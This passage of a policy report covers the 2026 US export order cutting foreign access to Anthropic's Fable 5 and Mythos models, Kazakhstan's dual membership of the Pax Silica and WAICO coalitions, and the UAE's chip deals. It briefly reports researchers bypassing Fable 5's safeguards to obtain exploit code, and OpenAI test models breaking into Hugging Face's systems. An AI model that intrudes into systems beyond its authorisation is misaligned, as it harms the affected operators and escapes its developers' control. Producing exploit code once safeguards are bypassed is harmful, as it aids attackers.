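*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some reason to worry about those services, though it is much harder to see how the regulation justifies cutting off users such as a Belgian hospital.

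A more basic question is whether someone who queries a hosted model receives an export at all. The 2025 controls on model weights concerned a file that could leave the country, but a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use. This suggests that House members thought the bureau lacked that power.

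One defence the government could offer for its reading is that access leaks the technology, because a rival can copy a model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same logic, access to a model should not count as an export just because someone could use it to make a copy, slowly and laboriously.

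The other defence is that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain the information someone needs to develop attack software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this arguable. But the defence only supports control over dangerous answers. To justify banning every answer, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

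Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later. The legal question still matters to third countries because, if its reading of the law is correct, the government could send a similar letter to any American company whose online software finds security flaws.

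### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also mentions a worry that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but this rests on a single source.

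Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers barred from Fable 5 could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government published no technical evidence to counter these tests, and Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

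Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. The later request to OpenAI suggests that a grudge was not the whole explanation, since it shows that officials were also worried about another company's model. The motive matters to allies because they can try to ease a security concern by protecting their data centres better, but can do little about a feud between Washington and a supplier.

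To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the restored models are slightly less convenient for users everywhere. The company promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warnings when its safeguards fail, and staff and computing power for joint research. Washington demanded all this from the company and nothing from third countries, which had no part in the talks about when their access would return.

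### What users and governments abroad lost

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had already built the new models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, generally with no remedy under their contracts. Customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, so buying through a different American company did not protect them.

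Close cooperation did not spare British users either. They lost access along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe's governments could not rely on AI that might disappear from one day to the next, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that he also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, complained that the administration was willing to export advanced chips to China while banning Britain from the best American models.

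*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three competing models launched after the order and interprets all three launches as responses to it. The Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from China's Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana offered a model that it described as free of export-control risk. The paper's interpretation is plausible for the advertising, but large models take a long time to train, so the models themselves must have been nearly finished when the order was issued.

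### Frontier models as part of national cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski think the order raised a more serious problem than inconvenience. They argue that attackers will get capable models through open weights or ordinary commercial accounts, and that defenders will need comparable models to keep up. A country whose supplier can withdraw those models therefore has a gap in its national defences.

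There is good evidence that cyberattacks are becoming cheaper. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on a simulated attack against a company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. None finished it, and they were fairly easy to detect. By July, the strongest American models were finishing a similar exercise in most attempts.

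Defenders have also had results with AI. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, found a critical flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite. Only attackers had known about it, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in about two months. IBM's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security saved an average of more than two million dollars per incident. This is weaker evidence, because such organisations probably have better security teams anyway and the study predates models like Mythos.

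One objection to this argument is that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as default passwords, which an organisation can find without Mythos. The head of the British agency expects AI to expose first the organisations that have neglected the basics. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, and say that a poor state would almost certainly get more protection today from spending on basic security than on training a model. That is a reason not to build a model, but subscribing to one costs far less, so a country can sensibly do that and fix its passwords too.

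Anthropic itself says that the slowest steps are now checking reported flaws, telling the people responsible and getting repairs installed, rather than finding the flaws. Older models are also good enough for much everyday defensive work, such as sorting through activity logs.

Countries without access to Mythos also benefit when others have it. If an American software company uses the model to repair its product, a hospital in Portugal that installs the update is safer too. But nobody abroad will repair software that only Portugal uses, for example in its tax office or water network. The need for a frontier model is therefore concentrated in fairly few places, mainly national cyber agencies, large infrastructure operators and software makers. Glasswing was meant to serve these institutions, and the foreign ones had to wait longer than ordinary Fable 5 users.

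### The satellite-navigation precedent

The possibility of losing GPS was enough to make Europe pay for Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a promise of access from the state that controls a system is never fully credible, even between allies. They think the problem is worse for AI because the models belong to private companies, which also have duties to shareholders and creditors. In June 2026 foreign users actually lost access to two AI models, so the motive to build an alternative should be stronger than it was with GPS.

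Building a European alternative could take too long. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, did not offer its first public services until December 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. That delay was tolerable because satellite navigation changes slowly, so a late system can still be as good as the original. AI models improve much faster, and a European model that matched Mythos 5 sixteen years late would be useless as a frontier model.

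AI users have an advantage that Europeans lacked in 2000, though, because they can already choose among several suppliers and download open-weight models. They are therefore more likely to respond to the order by keeping a second supplier in reserve. The White House gave similar advice to US national-security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum, which told them to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

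### Chinese models, or a better gate

Many critics predicted that the order would send customers to China. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may avoid American AI if Washington can withhold it at will, and that they would probably turn to Chinese products. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers.

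Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. They published this less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the increase must have come earlier. Low prices and good quality explain it better than the order does. The order may have added to the trend, particularly among governments, which worry more than programmers do about losing a supplier, but the OpenRouter figures can't show that.

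The case for some kind of control over such models is also strong. Mythos can find and exploit serious flaws, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. Two months before the order, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) had suggested that the United States and its partners should control access to running models as one layer of a broader system. Amodei himself had called for mandatory testing by outside experts two days before he received the letter, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

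Restricting access by nationality is a poor way to reduce these dangers, however. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No foreign user was involved, so a ban on foreign users would not have prevented it. The June order also left comparable models on sale. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. It concludes that such controls can provide extra time but not safety.

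Testing a model before release, under published criteria, would address the danger more directly and give foreign customers some warning. War on the Rocks argues that even a sound technical case needs such a process, but the June settlement didn't create one. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the parties settled through private letters, so outsiders don't know what would trigger another order or end it.

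The two views therefore conflict less than they appear to. Foreign customers can plan for a 30-day test, but not for a letter that takes effect the same evening. But even a well-run test would leave third countries at a disadvantage. If the government wants a cautious release to trusted partners first, those partners will probably be American, as they were for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

### Foreign access in December 2026

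Foreign companies and ministries can again buy the general version of Anthropic's best model, now Fable 5.2. It uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2, and the two are about equally good for most work. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. They differ in cybersecurity and some areas of biology, where Fable's safeguards intervene.

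Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate application routes for cyber defenders and life scientists. It sets no nationality condition, but it doesn't promise foreign organisations access. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, stated that as of September 2026 the previous version, Mythos 5.1, was open only to organisations in the United States. It is therefore uncertain whether the foreign institutions that joined Glasswing in June can use the newest version.

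A foreign security team may be able to use Anthropic's Opus 5.5 instead of Mythos 5.2, because the same verification programme offers advanced cyber functions on Opus. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on a test of simulated cyber operations, compared with 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) sent and $40 per million received, so price is unlikely to be the obstacle to using it, but confidentiality could be. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, so a foreign cyber agency would leave a record of its own weaknesses with an American company. Anthropic is preparing a system that would keep the data on the customer's side.

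Other American developers may face similar constraints. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading companies have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the main legal doubt about the June order in the government's favour and make a future order harder to challenge in court. Mayer Brown thinks existing law already allows the bureau to publish a technical definition of the models it wants to control, which would at least let foreign customers see in advance which models might be restricted.

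In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for the most advanced models before their release. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, promotes a separate AI Kill Switch Act. Judging by the article's title, that bill mainly addresses AI that escapes its developers' control.

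In July 2026 Washington was also reported to be considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models, the main substitute for American ones. Technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. If the United States did restrict Chinese models and pressed its allies to follow, the government that can cut off an allied country's access to American models could also take away its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise such countries to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computing power to run them.

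## Kazakhstan between the American and Chinese AI coalitions

On 25 June 2026, while Anthropic's two newest models were still switched off for all customers, Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed his country up to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition for AI supply chains, in Washington. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. No other country appears to belong to both. The Diffusion Rule and the June order concerned what third countries could buy, whereas the two coalitions raise the question of whether a country may work with both great powers on AI.

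### What Pax Silica's members sign

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, less vulnerable. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven signatories at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven. By August 2026 there were 25, including Germany, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had joined in February. Kazakhstan and the EU signed on the same day.

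The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is about 500 words long and mostly lists things the signatories "believe", "encourage" and "intend". They want to reduce excessive dependencies, coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, but don't define a trusted partner. The text doesn't mention China, and it contains no budget, deadlines, procedure for expelling members or clause about joining other groups.

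The June order showed how weak the promise of access is, since it made no exception for Britain, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which had all signed the Declaration in December.

Members of Pax Silica get some practical benefits. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects and encouragement to run joint projects and coordinate export controls. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of India's accession (2026) notes that some people see Pax Silica as a club whose members could cut others off at chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If so, the main attraction for a country without a chip industry would be to avoid being cut off.

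A second, looser document is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed it on 25 June. The signatories support regulation that favours innovation, joint research on energy and minerals, easier flows of venture capital and wider access to computing power. They also plan to explore exporting their AI technology together. They welcome both open and closed models, provided they are "trusted". This statement, too, has no clause against joining a rival body.

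### What WAICO's agreement provides

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total was 38 by mid-August, according to a South China Morning Post figure repeated in Stanciuc's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Indonesia are founding members.

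A council of members makes WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the council can admit non-members as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which summarises the agreement. WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries use AI through training, joint research and exchanges of policy experience. It also aims to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecoms body of post-Soviet states, also lists the technical functions of harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

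An agreement that sets up an intergovernmental organisation commits a state more than a declaration of beliefs does. But neither summary mentions any duty to use Chinese technology or to stay out of other groups, and WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August. More important obligations may come later, through standards. If a member's ministries adopt specifications written around Chinese systems, American systems may become harder to integrate, even if no rule forbids them. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or the gradual adoption of Chinese-led standards. It notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, which would make it harder for them to write alternatives.

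### What Kazakhstan brings and what it gets

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people and no frontier AI developer, but it has much of the fuel and metal that data centres and chip factories need. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan produced about 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium in 2025. Kazakh uranium made up 28 per cent of deliveries to American civilian reactors that year, second to Canada's. The country also produces copper, titanium, silver, aluminium and zinc, and its Ulba plant makes nuclear fuel pellets and beryllium, tantalum and niobium products. China dominates the supply of gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, and a mining company in Kazakhstan plans to produce 15 tonnes of it a year.

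Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state who runs Pax Silica, welcomed Kazakhstan for its minerals and its place on the Middle Corridor, a trade route from Central Asia across the Caspian Sea towards Europe. In return, Kazakhstan hopes for investment, technology transfer, and semiconductor and battery factories, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026). The summit also produced the Foundry School, a training programme developed with Stanford University for engineers and entrepreneurs from member countries.

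The largest American-linked project is a planned "data centre valley". *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press story published in Fortune, reports that the Kazakh government signed an investment deal for it in 2026 that involves Nvidia and is worth up to $10 billion. Cheap electricity is part of the appeal, especially now that data centres have become politically contentious in the United States. The $10 billion figure is the upper limit of an announced deal and does not show how many chips will arrive. Because Kazakhstan is on the 2023 licensing list, the Commerce Department could hold up the project even if the country is in good standing with Pax Silica.

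Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to local officials. This total covers one year's investment and isn't limited to AI, while the Nvidia deal's figure is an announced maximum, so the two aren't comparable. The investment also predates WAICO, so membership can't have caused it. President Xi Jinping met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July 2026 to expand cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad.

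Kazakhstan's AI software also comes from both the United States and China. It built its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, while its teachers use OpenAI's products under a national licence. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) describes both arrangements. They probably affect daily life more than either membership does, and they fit the country's long-standing "multi-vector" foreign policy of keeping practical relations with competing powers.

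### The letter that Washington drafted

On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In the draft, as Stanciuc recounts, the department warned them that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and rival initiatives, and urged them to choose deliberately. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. It did not name China. Kazakhstan's double membership had caused alarm in Washington. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether the wording would change, and the department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

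The choice of recipients was odd. The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment rather than a subscription, but only 25 parties had signed the Declaration by August, so at least ten of the 35 recipients had never made that commitment. They had signed only the looser statement. Neither text included a request to stay out of other groups, so the department was in effect trying to add that condition after the signing.

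By October, it was making much the same demand in public, telling the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The word "substantively" gives officials some discretion. They might accept a country that does little more than attend WAICO's meetings but reject one that adopts its standards or hosts its projects.

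The department had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to Alekeyev. There are no public reports of any state leaving either coalition over the dispute, or of Washington excluding one. Kazakhstan has not commented on the draft and continues to work with both sides. It benefits while the letter remains unsent because it does not have to reply. Washington may benefit too, since if Kazakhstan ignored a formal demand, officials would have to either expel a useful supplier or back down.

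### Why Washington wants exclusivity

The security argument is that a coalition sharing sensitive technology is only as safe as its least careful member. This is the trustworthiness half of Leicht's formula, and the Declaration's signatories accept it when they promise to cooperate against undue access to their technology. Helberg has held a broad version of this view for years. According to Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, Helberg's 2021 book *The Wires of War* treats competition with China over computing power, AI and their supply chains as decisive for geopolitics.

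Minerals are another reason. During the tariff war, China retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that it nearly monopolises. Washington wants suppliers that would keep delivering in such a crisis, and a supplier that also depends on China's goodwill is harder to count on.

The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules for AI. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, American officials rejected global governance of AI and promoted what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "real AI sovereignty". WAICO exists partly to promote global governance through the UN. A country that belongs to both coalitions has therefore endorsed two incompatible approaches, at least on paper.

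These reasons justify caution about particular projects more than a ban on membership. Joining WAICO does not give China access to Nvidia chips in a Kazakh data centre. Chinese engineers working there might, but Washington could prevent that through the conditions of a chip licence, as the Diffusion Rule would have done. It also seems inconsistent for Washington to ask third countries to shun a Chinese organisation while it considers selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China itself. Telling partners which organisations they may join also weakens Washington's promise to respect their sovereignty.

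### Why Beijing can afford openness

China presents WAICO as a response to poorer countries that want to close the digital divide, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Xi argued at the accompanying summit that no single country should monopolise AI. A week after the signing, China released a position paper at the UN on "digital sovereignty", the principle that each country may choose its own way of developing AI. Beijing can hardly uphold that principle and also object when a WAICO member joins Pax Silica.

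China also has less reason than the United States to demand exclusivity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing needs to court third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a powerful network of allies. The United States can also ration its chips and closed models, whereas much of what China offers is open-weight models, so China would gain little by threatening to cut off a country that joined Pax Silica.

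Openness may still serve Chinese interests. A wide membership gives Chinese companies contacts in many ministries and gives Chinese proposals on standards more votes. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and interprets the organisation as part of a long effort to build an alternative to existing rules. China's present tolerance may not last. If its developers took the lead or stopped publishing their weights, Beijing could restrict access to their models and might want to set conditions of its own.

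### Indonesia, Singapore and Chile

Indonesia has taken one of Kazakhstan's two steps by becoming a founding member of WAICO. Its nickel and copper would also make it a natural partner for Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said that Indonesia should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system", according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), a longer version of the Associated Press story. If Washington enforces its stated position, Indonesia will have to give up substantive work in WAICO before it can become a trusted partner. Trading a membership it already has for access would be politically harder than never joining.

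Singapore, by contrast, started in the American coalition, as one of the first countries to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, and says it is considering joining WAICO. It has more to lose than Indonesia because American AI companies are investing in Singapore. Anthropic, for example, is setting up an office there. Washington would also find Singapore harder to dismiss than Kazakhstan, because expelling one of the coalition's first members would embarrass the coalition.

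Chile has so far joined only the American side. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June, along with Argentina, Costa Rica and Panama, and is not among WAICO's first 37 members. Chile is the world's largest copper producer, so minerals alone don't determine whether a country hedges. It sells much of its copper to China and has not had to stop, so a mineral exporter can still join Pax Silica alone and trade heavily with China.

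*WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) argues that the two coalitions recruit from different levels of the same supply chain, not from rival ideological camps. This describes their early membership fairly well, with Japan and South Korea in the American coalition and many countries that mainly use imported AI in the Chinese one. It works less well for mineral producers, which are now in both.

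### Do swing countries have bargaining power?

Chan concludes that "swing countries", those whose alignment is still open, gain power from the rivalry because the two powers have different needs. Kazakhstan is the best available test of this claim. If Kazakhstan has gained bargaining power, one side should have made it a better offer because the other was competing, or tolerated something that side would otherwise have punished.

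There is little public evidence of an improved offer. The record Chinese investment came before either coalition had admitted Kazakhstan. Cheap power is an obvious commercial reason for the Nvidia deal, and nobody has shown that Washington supported it to keep Kazakhstan away from China. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, reasonably calls the accession an "investment signal", which is much less than a commitment to spend money.

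There is better evidence that Washington tolerates Kazakhstan's double membership. It objected in August and repeated the objection publicly in October, but had apparently done nothing about it by early November. Uranium may be one reason, since Kazakhstan supplies 28 per cent of American reactor operators' deliveries and they could not quickly replace it. Helberg would also lose his first Central Asian member if Kazakhstan left. Other possible explanations are bureaucratic delay and that keeping Kazakhstan in the coalition would do little harm, because membership gives it few enforceable rights.

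Kazakhstan would find it hard to use even its uranium as a threat. It needs the revenue, Canada is a larger supplier to the United States, and hinting that deliveries might stop would confirm the suspicion that Kazakhstan is unreliable. Its position therefore helps it avoid punishment more than it helps it bargain for chips or frontier models.

Kazakhstan has also used its freedom to try to influence rules and debates. On 6 November Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted an international meeting in Kazakhstan on AI security. Alekeyev argues that Kazakhstan offers Washington a platform for its preferred norms and Beijing an institutional presence, in return for a voice with both. He concedes that a country in its position supplies land, energy and raw materials while others keep the core technology. Hosting meetings won't change that, though it may earn Kazakhstan some goodwill.

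Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging". That is largely true if she means buying from both sides. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a deal for Nvidia chips, and a Saudi AI company built a platform on a Chinese open model. But the coalitions, which had 25 and 38 members in August, shared only one known member. Most governments either see little benefit in joining both or expect trouble if they do. Buying from both sides attracts less attention than joining both coalitions and is easier to reverse.

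### Is the time for hedging running out?

Experts interviewed for the Associated Press story think the period in which countries can choose freely may be ending. Washington's statements support this view. When Pax Silica began in December 2025, it made no public demand for exclusivity. Eight months later the State Department had drafted such a demand, and two months after that it had officially stated one in public.

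Its actions support them less. Kazakhstan has kept both memberships, Singapore is still openly considering a second, and WAICO gained nine members in its first month. Most of those nine joined before Reuters revealed the draft letter, so their decision to join shows WAICO's appeal rather than defiance of Washington. Pressure from only one side may also be easier to resist, since giving in to Washington means losing a relationship with China, and no country has yet lost anything by refusing.

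That would change if Washington tied WAICO membership to the chip export licences it controls. Kazakhstan would lose some introductions to investors and places in a training programme if it were expelled from Pax Silica, but it would lose the whole data centre valley project if the United States refused to license the chips. The Commerce Department could take WAICO membership into account in licensing decisions without announcing a new rule.

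Hedging could also become harder even if neither side issues an ultimatum. A data centre full of American chips ties its owner to American suppliers and security conditions for years, and national standards based on Chinese systems would tie Kazakhstan to China in a similar way. Kazakhstan has the most freedom now, before the data centres exist and WAICO has written any standards, but it has also yet to gain much from its two memberships.

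## The United Arab Emirates: aligning in return for chips

Of the countries in this report, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in picking a patron. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in January 2026 and, unlike Kazakhstan, has not joined China's rival organisation. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, "We are not hedging." The UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology.

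### How G42 gave up China

The UAE conducts its side of the exchange mainly through G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. G42 used to hedge between the US and China. It had Huawei equipment and stakes in Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried that American technology could reach China through it. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* notes that the UAE's ties to China limited its access to American chips under President Biden.

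In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. A month later the chairman of the House committee on China, Mike Gallagher, still asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. By February 2024 G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

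Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April. The companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", drawn up in consultation with both governments, which set binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) describes the partnership as a product of two competing American aims. Policymakers wanted to keep control of chips through export licences, but also to use business ties to draw the UAE out of China's technological orbit.

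G42 waited almost two years after Peng's announcement before Washington let it buy Nvidia's newest chips directly. A company that follows G42's example has to break with China first, without knowing when it will get chips or how many.

### The terms of May 2025

The UAE also promised money before it had a chip deal. In March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoun met President Trump, the UAE committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework, according to the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025). On 15 May, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) puts the visit's commercial deals at over $200 billion.

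The UAE also promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, is a $30 billion project. At that price, matching the whole five-gigawatt campus would cost $150 billion, about a tenth of the ten-year pledge. The wording seems to let the UAE count projects it only partly finances, so the actual cost could be much lower.

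Neither government published the number of chips. The usual figure is 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, possibly until 2030. It comes from people who described a draft agreement to Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025). G42 would get 100,000 a year, and American companies would get most of the rest. The Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department formally rescinded in November 2026, would have capped the country at about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips over three years, not counting chips belonging to approved companies. Fast Company Middle East cites an estimate by the analyst Lennart Heim that five gigawatts could power 2.5 million B200s, which equals five years of imports at the reported rate.

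G42 builds the campus, but American companies run the data centres and use them to sell cloud services to the region. The computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). American firms may also use part of G42's fifth, since SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* expects the big cloud companies to rent some of those chips.

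The UAE's security duties resemble those the Diffusion Rule would have placed on approved companies. It has to prevent diversion, help check who the customers are and bring its national security regulations closer to America's. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) also commits the first data centre to American security standards.

### What has arrived

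The first licences covered only data centres that American companies operate in the UAE and excluded G42, according to Tom's Hardware (*U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, welcomed the decision and pointed to Emirati investments in American data centres, chip factories and minerals. In May 2026 he confirmed that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE but did not say how many.

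The campus is at an early stage. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by December 2026 Khazna, a G42 company, had finished the two buildings meant to hold the first 200 megawatts, but commissioning, the testing that precedes normal use, was only beginning. The embassy had promised 500 megawatts in 2026. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

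| | Announced or reported in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips for the whole country | Up to 500,000 a year | Some delivered, number unpublished |
| Nvidia chips for G42 | 100,000 a year | 35,000 authorised in November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 megawatts | 200 megawatts built, not yet in normal service |

At Heim's ratio of about two kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts would run some 100,000 B200s. That is a large cluster for a country of about eleven million people, and far more than the Diffusion Rule's national cap. Nineteen months after the campus was announced, the 200 megawatts is 4 per cent of its announced capacity.

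### The licence-free list

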